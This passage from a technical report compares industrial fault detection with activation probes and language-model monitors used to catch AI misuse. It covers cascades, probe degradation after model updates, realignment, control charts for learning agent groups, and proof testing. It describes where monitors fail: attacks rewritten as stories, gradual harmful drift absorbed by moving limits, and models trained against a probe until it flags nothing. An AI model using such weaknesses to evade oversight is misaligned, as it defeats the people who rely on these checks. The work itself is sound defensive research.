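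Taking the highest score in the prompt avoids the dilution, but gives a harmless prompt up to a million chances to cross the threshold. The researchers' preferred design is a compromise. It has ten sets of learned weights, called heads. Each computes a weighted average over a sliding window of ten tokens:

window score = (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₁₀v₁₀) ÷ (α₁ + α₂ + … + α₁₀)

Here v is a token's score and α is the weight the probe gives it. The probe then takes the highest window score in the prompt. In the example, a window over the ten harmful tokens scores 5 however long the prompt is. A single odd token has less effect unless the probe gives it most of the weight.

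The table gives results on the long prompts:

| Detector | Attacks missed | False alarms on harmless code |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest window (preferred) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
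| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses language models to rewrite a program many times and keeps the versions that score best. It found a probe design about as good as the researchers' own. The choice of design affected error far more than random variation between training runs. The best design had a typical overall error of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for the averaging probe, while picking the best of 100 training runs usually lowered a design's error by only about 0.003.

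No detector was best on every kind of input. The preferred probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several messages and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer, 14% and 21%, but these were also its two worst categories. Because the same kinds of attack are hard for both the probe and the larger model, their errors are unlikely to be independent.

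### A cascade with two thresholds

Google DeepMind's researchers combined the probe with a larger model in a cascade, meaning a cheap detector followed by an expensive one. Their cascade has two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the prompt passes.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the cascade flags the prompt at once.
- If it lies between them, a larger model reads the prompt and decides.

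The larger model also checks prompts that the probe scores as mildly suspicious but would not flag on its own. The cascade can therefore catch attacks that the probe would miss, which a second check run only on alarms could not do.

The gain depends on how low the developer sets the lower threshold. In the service with a million conversations, suppose a lower threshold sends 8% of harmless conversations and 9 of the 10 bad ones to the larger model, and the cascade flags only conversations that the larger model has checked. If the larger model again flags 90% of the bad conversations it reads and 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers get 8 real cases and 800 false alarms. The service catches about two more bad conversations a day, but the larger model reads eight times as many conversations and the review work requires nearly three posts instead of less than one.

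In Google DeepMind's tests, the probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash, and sending more raised it. Using the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage cost more and gave worse results.

These comparisons use a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The uncertainty is large and most of the error ranges overlap, so the savings are much better established than the small differences in accuracy.

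A false-alarm rate that looks low in these tests can still create too much work for reviewers. On short, harmless coding prompts, the preferred probe raised false alarms 0.7% of the time and Flash 0.3%. In a million such prompts, that would be 7,000 and 3,000 false alarms, which would take about 24 and 10 posts to review. If their errors were independent, only about 21 harmless prompts would trigger both. The real number is probably higher because the two seem to struggle with the same inputs, such as attacks disguised as stories.

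### A probe that follows an agent's work

In November 2026, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI published *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The paper reports that a probe reading the activations of the company's 501-billion-parameter model, Beam, outperformed language-model monitors on long agent sessions. In these sessions, the model writes commands, runs tools and reads the results over many steps.

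The probe has about 350,000 parameters. At every token it updates a small running summary of the session, so its score can depend on earlier messages. To train it, Alfano and colleagues divided each session into chunks, each with one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each chunk separately. Most monitors learn from one label for a whole message or conversation. The training data contained more than a million labelled chunks, and detection was still improving at that size.

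Training a probe with a label for each chunk helps it learn where in a session the harm is. If a user asks for help with an attack and the model refuses, the probe's score should rise during the request and fall during the refusal. A developer could then send reviewers only the sessions in which the model went on to help. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe with one label per session, it was worse at locating harm but better at detecting whether a session contained any.

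With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test, and Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, detected 72.7%. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it was trained on the task and Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model with a prompt. The test also excluded chunks on which the labelling model gave inconsistent answers, so it probably contains fewer borderline cases than real use.

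The harmless sessions in that test were deliberately difficult. Alfano and colleagues also ran the monitors, with thresholds set in advance for the same 5% limit, on 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The last column converts the results into review posts for a million such sessions a day:

| Monitor | Harmless sessions flagged | Posts at 12 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The new probe | 0.56% | 19 |
| Probe without a running summary | 0.65% | 23 |
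| Attention probe | 1.62% | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reading the text | 0.09% | 3 |
| Kimi K3, reading the text | 0.03% | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, reading the text | 0.00% | 0 |

The comparison is not exact because the language models judged each session as a whole with their own thresholds, while the probes could raise an alarm at any token. GLM-5.3 Flash raised no false alarms in 3,217 sessions, but its true rate could be as high as 0.12%, which would mean 1,200 false alarms and four posts.

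A stricter setting, meant to flag at most 1% of harmless validation sessions, cut the new probe's false alarms on ordinary coding to 0.09%, or about three posts. Because the language models had low false-alarm rates, one could be used to check the sessions the probe flags. At the 5% setting, the probe would send it only about one in 180 harmless sessions. The numbers don't show how many of the probe's false alarms the language model would remove, because that again depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

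The probe did less well on isolated requests. On a set of 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity questions, all three language models distinguished harmful from harmless questions better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. At the stricter setting, the probe caught 68% of the harmful questions and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught 58% and flagged 0.13%. A developer would therefore have to choose between the probe and a language model based on the kind of traffic, or use both.

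Alfano and colleagues then replayed successful attacks found by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Without the probe, 8.27% of all attempts succeeded. With it, the rate fell to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the model's answer. At least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, down from 77 without the probe. The attacker had worked against Beam without the probe and had no chance to adapt to it, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

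When the probe shared a graphics processor with the model and 64 people used the system at once, output speed fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss of output speed to 0.6% but required five processors instead of four. In a cascade, a developer would also have to account for the second model's computation and the reviewers' time.

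The study did not test human reviewers, but the length of its test sessions gives a rough idea of how long a review could take. The median session had 19,200 tokens, and the longest had more than 220,000. The median session would take roughly an hour to read if it were ordinary prose, so a reviewer could handle about one session an hour instead of 12. Knowing which chunk set off the alarm would shorten the search, but the reviewer may still need the earlier messages to judge it. In one of the study's examples, a user asks an agent to overwrite a company's billing records and presents this as routine cleanup. The commands alone do not show whether the user has permission.

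## Keeping detectors valid as the system changes

Engineers build a detector from records of a system's past behavior, but the system then changes. In a plant, sensors drift, equipment wears and operators switch to other products. Engineers can keep updating the baseline to follow these changes, but the baseline may then follow a slow fault too. A language model usually changes in steps, when its developer retrains or compresses it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes on two small models. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, often made the probes much less accurate, while compression rarely did. Duan could restore most of the lost accuracy without new labels.

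### Four changes that look alike

Suppose a heat exchanger warms a liquid, and over six months the temperature reading at its outlet falls by two degrees. At least four different causes could produce the same downward line:

| Cause | What has happened | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | The thermometer has begun to read too low | Compare it with a second thermometer | Recalibrate the thermometer |
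| Equipment aging | Deposits on the tubes slow the transfer of heat, as they do every year | Compare with earlier years | Update the baseline until the next cleaning |
| New operating mode | The plant has moved in stages to a heavier feedstock | Read the production schedule | Use a baseline for that feedstock |
| Slow fault | A leaking bypass valve lets more and more liquid skip the exchanger | Inspect the valve | Repair the valve |

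If the baseline stays fixed, slow, normal changes in the system cause false alarms. *Recursive PCA for adaptive process monitoring* (Li, Yue and colleagues) proposes updating the PCA model for this reason. *An improved weighted recursive PCA algorithm for adaptive fault detection* (Portnoy, Melendez and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem with aging equipment. But updating is the wrong response when the slow change is a fault, such as a drifting thermometer or a leaking valve.

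Engineers can distinguish some of these cases by checking how the readings change over time as well as their values. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) uses a separate set of statistics for each. During a real fault, both sets stayed above their limits, which showed that the fault had disturbed the process dynamics. A method that used only the values detected the change but could not distinguish a fault from a move to a new operating condition. A drifting thermometer would probably still resemble a new operating condition on these statistics, because it follows every rise and fall correctly and is wrong only about the level.

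### Updating the baseline

Recursive PCA adjusts the baseline after each reading. For each sensor, the software first updates the mean and the variance:

new mean = α × old mean + (1 − α) × reading

new variance = α × old variance + (1 − α) × (reading − new mean)²

The forgetting factor α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.99, the newest reading counts for 1% of the mean, and its weight halves every 69 readings. *Monitoring nonstationary processes based on recursive cointegration analysis and elastic weight consolidation* (2021) instead sets α to k/(k + 1) after k readings. This gives the ordinary average of all readings so far, so the baseline adapts more and more slowly. Moving-window PCA is simpler and recalculates the model each time from, say, the last 1,000 readings.

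*Process Fault Diagnosis Using Recursive Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (Wang, Krüger and Irwin, 2005) sets out the remaining steps. The software updates the correlations between sensors, then the PCA directions, and finally the limits for T² and Q. It has to score each reading before using it to update the model, because the update moves the baseline towards the reading. With α = 0.8, a reading 10 centimetres above the old mean is only 8 centimetres above the new one.

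A model that keeps updating can still detect a sudden fault. Wang, Krüger and Irwin simulated a refinery's catalytic cracking unit with 23 variables, whose normal behavior kept changing. After 950 minutes they simulated a blockage that cut the flow of catalyst by 1%, and both T² and Q rose sharply. They then compared the PCA model just before the fault with the one just after it. The largest changes were all in how other variables related to the level of catalyst in one pipe, which would have helped an operator find the blockage.

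However, the alarm may not last. Suppose the tank has one residual a day, with a normal mean of zero and an alarm threshold 10 centimetres from the baseline, and the level sensor suddenly starts to read 30 centimetres too high. If the software updates the baseline on every reading with α = 0.8, the residual differs from the baseline by 30, 24, 19.2, 15.4, 12.3 and 9.8 centimetres on successive days. The alarm stops on the sixth day, although the sensor still reads 30 centimetres too high.

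Engineers therefore update the baseline only with readings that the detector classifies as normal. When a sensor fails, the baseline then stays unchanged, and the alarm continues until someone repairs the sensor. The alarm also continues when a plant switches to a new product, until someone confirms that the change was intended.

### How an updating baseline absorbs a slow fault

The rule does not help if every reading looks normal. Suppose the level sensor drifts upward by 1 centimetre a day instead of jumping. The table gives the results in centimetres, with α still at 0.8:

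| Day | Residual | Baseline from the day before | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 11 | 11 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 15.1 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 45.0 | 5.0 |

A fixed baseline of zero would raise an alarm on day 11. The updating baseline never does, even when the sensor is half a metre wrong, because it follows the drift at a constant distance:

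final difference = drift per day ÷ (1 − α) = 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 centimetres

With α = 0.95, the difference would eventually reach 20 centimetres, and the alarm would sound on day 14. It would also sound for any harmless change faster than half a centimetre a day. Engineers' choice of α therefore sets how fast they expect normal aging to be. The detector cannot determine this from the readings, which are the same whether the change is harmless or not.

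### Separate models for operating modes

A gradually updating baseline is also wrong for a while after every sudden change of product. Zhang, Zhou and Chen (2020), in *Monitoring multimode processes*, note that plants change mode because of new raw materials, product specifications or maintenance, and that recursive methods suit slow switching. For faster switching, engineers can transform the data so that one model fits all modes, or identify the mode and then use a separate model for it. Both approaches usually require data from every mode before training.

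If engineers instead retrain a single model each time a new mode appears, it may lose what it learned about earlier ones. Zhang, Zhou and Chen borrowed a remedy from AI research called elastic weight consolidation. When their software fits PCA to a new mode, it minimizes

error on the new mode + penalty for departing from the old model

with a larger penalty for the parts that mattered most in the old mode. The engineers can then discard the old data. The method assumes that the modes are similar, that each is steady, and that the plant moves quickly from one to the next.

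The detector recognizes an operating mode by the means and standard deviations of the sensor readings. A large fault changes these too, so software that creates a new mode whenever the readings settle at a new level could mistake a fault for normal operation. The production schedule is a useful check because it does not depend on the sensors.

A developer could keep separate baselines for different uses of a language model. Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to their fault-free examples after a person had confirmed they were harmless. This in effect added one new mode. But a chatbot's uses overlap, and no production schedule shows which use applies.

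### Management of change

Some changes make an alarm useless without altering the readings it depends on during normal operation, so no statistic calculated from those readings would reveal the problem. Suppose the tank's low-level alarm sounds at 1 metre. With the old outlet pump, the level fell by at most half a metre an hour, so operators had at least two hours to respond. Engineers then fit a pump that can lower the level by 2 metres an hour, which can leave operators only 30 minutes.

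Plants deal with such cases through management of change, a procedure in which someone reviews the consequences of a modification before it is made. Nobody did this at Milford Haven. When a change affects alarms, the reviewer checks the record of each one to see whether its threshold, priority and operator response still make sense. The US rule on process safety requires a written procedure for changes but exempts a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a pump for an identical one.

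An AI developer who adopted this procedure would have to decide which model updates are close enough to replacements in kind, and Duan's results give a first answer.

### What model updates do to probes

Duan trained four kinds of linear probe on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first detects harmful requests, and the second detects personal data. The third, the refusal probe, separates unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe. The fourth detects high stakes in conversations built from templates. Each probe reads the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions of each on different samples.

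Duan then updated the models in 12 ways and left the probes unchanged. Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The other seven used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights without changing the original ones. Six of these came from training the model to do one of three things: follow general instructions, refuse unsafe requests or remove personal data. Duan tested each kind of training both with the new weights kept separate and with them merged into the model. The seventh, QLoRA, applied the safety training to a quantized model.

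Three of the quantized versions were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, sample and update. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure:

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
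| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all forms of quantization, 1.9% of cases had a big drop. LoRA damaged almost exactly the same probes whether its weights were kept separate or merged into the model, so the damage comes from the training itself and not from how the software runs the trained model.

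The kind of probe mattered almost as much as the kind of update:

| Probe | Original AUROC (median) | Big drops | Failures | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% | −3 points |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −12 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10 points |
| Personal data | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −7 points |

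A third of the cases behind these percentages are quantization, which did little harm. Judging by Duan's totals, more than 80% of the personal-data probes had a big drop after fine-tuning alone. For alarms, the results in the last column are worse than the AUROC figures indicate. The median high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 of AUROC, but the median loss of recall at a strict false-alarm rate was 12 points.

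The true losses could be larger for many faults, because these probes use the user's request, while lies, false reports and skipped approvals occur in what the model writes or does. In a smaller comparison of 12 cases, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on the model's answer and by 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

Duan also tried to predict which probes would perform worse before testing them on the updated model. The predictor used facts known in advance, such as the type of update, the layer and how well the probe separated its training examples. If a developer could recheck only 30% of the probes, using the predictor to choose them would catch up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler selection methods. The predictor was only slightly better than simple averages on a model that was not used to build it. Duan recommends using it to decide which probes to check first, not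 as a reason to skip the rest.

Duan concludes that any fine-tuning should trigger a new check of the probes, which amounts to management of change. Quantization is closer to a replacement in kind, but Duan advises spot checks rather than a full exemption because a few probes degraded.

### Why retrained probes recover

Duan trained a new probe on the updated model in 42 cases, and the new probes regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The activations still carried the information, but in a different direction.

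Suppose a model has two activations, and harmful requests differ from harmless ones by 3 standard deviations in the first. The probe has weights (1, 0). Fine-tuning then rotates the difference by 37 degrees, to the direction (0.8, 0.6). The old probe now separates harmful from harmless requests by only 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 standard deviations, while a new probe with weights (0.8, 0.6) separates them by the full 3.

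The table shows what this turn does to a strong probe and to a weak one, if the scores are normally distributed and the other variation is equal in every direction:

| Separation before and after | AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 → 2.4 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 75% → 53% |
| 1.45 → 1.16 | 0.85 → 0.79 | 19% → 12% |

The weak probe loses more AUROC, as Duan's personal-data probe did, and the strong one loses more recall, as Duan's high-stakes probe did. Among Duan's four probes, the higher a probe's original AUROC, the better it resisted big drops. Personal-data probes may therefore be fragile partly because they were weak to begin with, though four probes are too few to be sure. Duan suggests two other reasons: personal data is a narrow feature of the text that training may easily displace, and two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model on personal-data text.

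A strong probe can thus still work after a considerable rotation, at least as measured by AUROC. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports such a case for models distilled from another model's outputs. It also cites evidence that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model reconstruct the activations of its chat version 7% to 8% worse, and that the same features fire in different patterns. Detectors built from such features, like GateWatch's rules, would need rechecking too.

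AUROC does not show whether the alarm threshold still works. Suppose harmful requests score between 2 and 4, harmless ones between −2 and 0, and the threshold is 1. If an update lowers every score by 4, the AUROC is still perfect, but the monitor flags nothing. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a similar shift in models trained against a probe. The scores of harmful and harmless answers both fell until the unchanged probe flagged no harmful answers. The two classes remained separable, and probes that the researchers kept retraining rotated by up to about 90 degrees to follow them. Ordinary fine-tuning does not push against a probe, so it may cause smaller shifts, but a developer still has to recheck the threshold as well as the AUROC.

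### Realigning activations without labels

Retraining needs labelled examples for every behavior. Duan's cheaper repair needs only ordinary text. The developer runs the same texts through the old model and the new one, which gives pairs of activation lists. The software then finds a matrix A that turns each new list into the closest match for its old partner, and the old probe reads the result:

score = w·(A × new activations) + b

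In the example, A turns (0.8, 0.6) back into (1, 0). Fitting A requires no labels, only a record of which two lists came from the same text. One matrix serves every probe at that layer, so a developer with 60 probes on one layer would need to fit it only once. The developer has to keep the old model or its saved activations.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cases. In 105 of them the probe had not degraded enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111, so no case needed new labels. As a check, Duan also tried random rotations and matrices fitted to wrongly paired texts, and both made the probes much worse.

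A probe counts as repaired here if it regained at least half of the AUROC it had lost or rose above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and recovered to 0.71 would qualify. Most probes did better. The personal-data probes returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and the harmful-request probes to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. Duan reports the repairs only in AUROC, so it is unclear how much recall the probes regained at a strict false-alarm rate.

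A matrix can fit the paired texts more closely yet transfer probes less well. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) used unlabelled text to move probes between models, and compared rigid rotations, which preserve distances and angles, with more flexible maps. The flexible maps matched the paired texts more closely, but the probes worked better after a rigid rotation. The simplest probes, based on the difference between the average activations of the two classes, transferred best.

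### Describing activations by their angles

Developers could also avoid the problem by training probes on something that changes less than the activations themselves. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by its angles to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. For activations u and an anchor's activations v,

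angle = arccos(u·v ÷ (length of u × length of v))

With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. If a text has activations (2, 1) and two anchors have (1, 0) and (0, 1), the angles are 27 and 63 degrees. Rotating all three by 90 degrees gives (−1, 2), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the angles stay the same. Bakker and Louizos join the activations of all layers into one list before calculating the angles, so nobody has to match layers between models.

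They used this method to carry probes between separately trained models. An ordinary probe is useless for that. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and activations, yet ordinary probes moved from one to the other performed at chance on trivia questions. The table gives AUROCs for anchored probes:

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
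|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers (BeaverTails prompts) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answers (Toxic-chat prompts) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Transfer sometimes fails. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the transferred maths probe scored 0.52, close to guessing, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. A developer without labels for the new model would not have known that the transferred probe had failed. Transfer also lowers recall more than AUROC. In a related safety test, AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.84, while recall at a 10% false-alarm rate fell from 82% to about 60%.

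Bakker and Louizos also repeated part of Duan's experiment. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusals, using 256 or 512 examples, and measured how much AUROC the refusal probe lost, in hundredths:

| Model | Ordinary probes | Anchored, all layers | Anchored, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0 to 9.8 | 3.3 to 4.2 | 4.0 to 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 to 8.1 | 0.1 to 1.2 | 6.5 to 13.0 |

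Anchors across all layers helped a great deal. Combining the layers seems to matter more than the fact that angles survive a rotation, since anchored probes on a single layer did worse than ordinary ones on the larger model. Preserved angles probably don't explain the improvement. In this test, the anchors' activations came from the old model and stayed fixed. If fine-tuning had simply rotated all the activations together, recalculating the anchors' activations with the new model should have worked better, but it gave no reliable improvement.

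The results for ordinary probes in this table contradict part of Duan's ranking. Duan found refusal probes the most stable of the four, with big drops in at most 12% of the fine-tuning cases. Bakker and Louizos used the same kind of probe and one of the same models, and saw average losses of about 0.05 to 0.08 on that model. The two studies used different fine-tuning data, which may explain the difference. A developer should therefore still recheck a type of probe that remained stable through someone else's update.

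### Control charts for groups of AI agents

A model's weights stay the same between updates, and so do its activations for a given text. This is an advantage over an industrial plant, whose sensors and pumps age. But an AI agent with a memory can change its behavior even when its weights stay the same, and agents that exchange information can change one another's behavior.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated a group of five agents that answered questions from memory and asked one another for information. The answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time. Agents that never replaced an old answer soon fell to about 20% accuracy on those 10, so a group has to keep learning to be useful.

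The researchers reduced all the agents' answers at each step to one number and plotted it on a Shewhart chart. They tried fixed limits, set from an early period, and moving limits, set from the most recent 200 steps. With fixed limits, the chart raised repeated alarms as the agents learned, although nothing was wrong. Moving limits avoided most of these false alarms.

Moving limits have the same weakness as the tank's updating baseline. In the simulations, they detected an abrupt harmful change in one agent, but a gradual enough change could go largely unnoticed because the limits moved with it. Replacing the Shewhart chart with a CUSUM does not solve the problem, because a CUSUM with a moving reference also absorbs lasting changes, and one with a fixed reference adds up legitimate learning until it raises a false alarm.

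Helm and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that moving limits always have this weakness. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every harmful change. Their experiments also differ from real use. The runs that measured how often alarms occurred used a simple formula instead of the language model, and the charts used data from later steps, which a live monitor would not have. The monitor had access only to the agents' answers. Helm and colleagues expect the same trade-off for monitors that use activations, but nobody has tested this.

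### Keeping a fixed reference beside a moving one

Helm and colleagues recommend using more than one chart. For the tank, engineers could keep the updating baseline to catch sudden faults and add a second alarm that sounds when the baseline has moved more than 20 centimetres since the last calibration. For the sensor that drifts by 1 centimetre a day, the second alarm sounds on day 24, which is 13 days later than with a fixed baseline alone. The updating baseline alone would never have raised an alarm.

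The drawback is an occasional inspection that finds nothing wrong. If harmless aging moves the baseline by 5 centimetres a year, the second alarm will sound about every four years, which is easy to accept. If aging moves it by 5 centimetres a week, the alarm will sound every month, and engineers will be tempted to raise the limit until it no longer protects the tank. The compromise works best when harmless change is much slower than the faults that matter. It also depends on an accurate last calibration, because any sensor error present then carries over into both alarms.

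For probes, a fixed set of labelled conversations could serve as the reference. A developer can run the same texts through every version of a model, which an engineer can't do with a reactor. After each update, the developer would compare the probe's recall with its recall on both the first version and the previous one. If each of ten updates lowered recall by 2 points, each loss would look negligible, but a probe that started at 70% would end at 50%. This approach is an inference from plant practice, since Duan tested only single updates, not a long series.

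Such a set works well for probes that read users' requests, because a harmful request remains harmful whichever model reads it. It works less well for probes that detect lies or false reports, because the old texts show how an earlier model misbehaved, and the new one may do it differently. The developer would have to add new examples while keeping the old ones for comparison.

Choosing the reference is even harder for agents that learn. When a plant's baseline shifts, an engineer can look up whether anyone changed the feedstock. There is no such record when agents pick up information from one another, so someone has to read what they learned and decide whether it was acceptable.

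## Testing whether the detectors still work

A detector that raises no alarms may have nothing to detect, or it may have stopped working. Plants test their safety equipment at regular intervals to find out which, and a formula relates the test interval to the chance that the equipment fails when needed. Probes need such tests too. In one study, a probe missed under 3% of malicious prompts, but nearly 15% when each message had about three typing errors. In another, probes caught more sabotage by AI agents than most monitors that read text did. Both studies used altered or planted cases, which may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

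### The silent alarms at Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in southern England was filling with petrol. According to *Buncefield*, the report by regulators at the COMAH Competent Authority, the tank's level gauge stuck at 3:05 in the morning. The tank's three high-level alarms all relied on that gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch that should have closed the inlet valves when the tank was full also failed. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37, and the vapour exploded shortly after 6:00. More than 40 people were hurt, and the fire lasted five days.

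The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever set off the alarm circuit as if the tank were full, and returning it to horizontal put the switch back in service. If the lever dropped below horizontal, the switch was disabled. A padlock should have held the lever in place, but the installers thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off, so a routine test could leave the switch disabled.

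A residual comparing the petrol delivered with the change in measured level could have exposed the stuck gauge, because the tank kept filling while the reading stayed the same.

If a probe raises no alarms at all, something may have broken, because even a good probe raises some false alarms. A probe with a false-alarm rate of 0.001% should raise about ten false alarms a day if it monitors a million harmless conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance of a day with none is about 1 in 20,000, so something has probably broken. A normal number of alarms is weaker evidence that the probe works, since a probe can keep raising false alarms after it has stopped catching faults.

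### How often to test

A safety instrumented system is a set of sensors, logic and valves that shuts down a process when it becomes dangerous. It may do nothing for years, so a failure can stay hidden until the day the plant needs it. A proof test is a periodic check meant to find such failures. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the usual approximation:

average probability of failure on demand = λ × τ ÷ 2

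Here λ is the rate of hidden failures and τ is the time between tests. A failure is equally likely at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. With 0.2 hidden failures a year and a test every year, the system is out of action 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5). Monthly tests reduce this to 0.8%. The approximation works when λ × τ is small. For the yearly tests, the exact figure is 9.4%.

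The formula assumes that tests find every failure, but they often don't. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists several reasons. Some parts, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, can't survive a test. Others can't be tested while the plant is running, or can be tested only by exposing workers to danger. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls the assumption "overly optimistic for many applications".

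Engineers often combine frequent partial tests with rarer full ones. Closing a shutdown valve completely would stop production, so they may move it 15% of the way, which is enough to show whether it has stuck. If the partial test finds a share C of the failures, Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, give the average as

C × λ × (partial interval) ÷ 2 + (1 − C) × λ × (full interval) ÷ 2

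With 0.2 hidden failures a year and C = 80%, the results are:

| Schedule | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Full test every year | 0.100 |
| Full test every month | 0.008 |
| Partial test every month, full test every year | 0.027 |
| Partial test every month, full test every five years | 0.107 |

The last schedule has 60 partial tests for every full one and is still slightly worse than one full test a year. In the third, switching from monthly to daily partial tests would lower the figure only from 0.027 to about 0.020, because the partial test cannot find the remaining failures.

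### Which assumptions a probe breaks

The formula also assumes a constant failure rate. A probe's weights do not wear out, so its failures come mostly from changes around it, such as fine-tuning the model, new software for collecting activations, or a new group of users. Failures will therefore cluster around these changes, and a test right after each change is more useful than the same test on a fixed date.

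A set of labelled test conversations is a partial test, because it contains only the kinds of misbehavior somebody thought to include. Rausand and Lundteigen write that a perfect test is done under the same conditions as a real demand. Short, tidy prompts do not meet that standard if real misbehavior happens many steps into an agent's task.

Repairs also have to be quick. If the plant keeps running without protection during repairs, the average rises by λ × repair time. If a developer tests monthly but needs a month to collect labels and retrain the probe, the repair time adds 0.017 to the average of 0.008, which triples it. Realigning the activations without labels, as Duan did, could shorten the repair.

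Backup detectors help less than you would expect from their number, because one fault can disable several at once. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a system with three sensors, two of which must work. Each sensor has an average of one hidden failure per million hours, and engineers test them yearly. If 10% of failures disable all three sensors at once, those shared failures account for about 87% of the probability that the system fails when needed. Similarly, sixty probes that read one layer through the same software could all fail together.

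Finally, the formula treats a detector as either working or broken, but even a working probe misses some faults. A probe with 70% recall catches 63% of faults if it is out of action a tenth of the time, and just over 69% with the monthly tests. Better testing can't raise the share above 70%.

### Planting faults on purpose

Fault injection means creating or imitating a fault to see whether the detector responds. The lever at Buncefield did this for only part of the system. It set off the alarm circuit without the tank's floating lid lifting the switch's weight, so the test could not show whether a rising lid would trigger the switch.

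An AI developer can likewise test part of the monitoring system or all of it. Feeding an artificially high score into the alarm software checks only that an alarm reaches a reviewer. Sending a known bad conversation through the live system also checks that the software reads the right activations, that the probe recognizes them and that the alarm threshold is still suitable. For dangerous behavior, the developer can use a copy of the model with simulated tools, which is much easier than causing a real emergency to test a refinery's alarms.

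The number of planted faults a test needs depends on how large a drop in performance it must detect. If a probe normally catches 70% of faults, the chance that it misses all of ten independent ones is about 6 in a million, so ten are enough to reveal a probe that has stopped working. Detecting a drop from 70% to 50% takes about 100. If the probe fails the test when it catches 60 or fewer, a probe that still catches 70% of faults fails about 2% of the time, and one that catches only 50% passes about 2% of the time. The test also needs harmless cases, because a probe that flags everything would catch every planted fault.

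### Faults that no threshold can find

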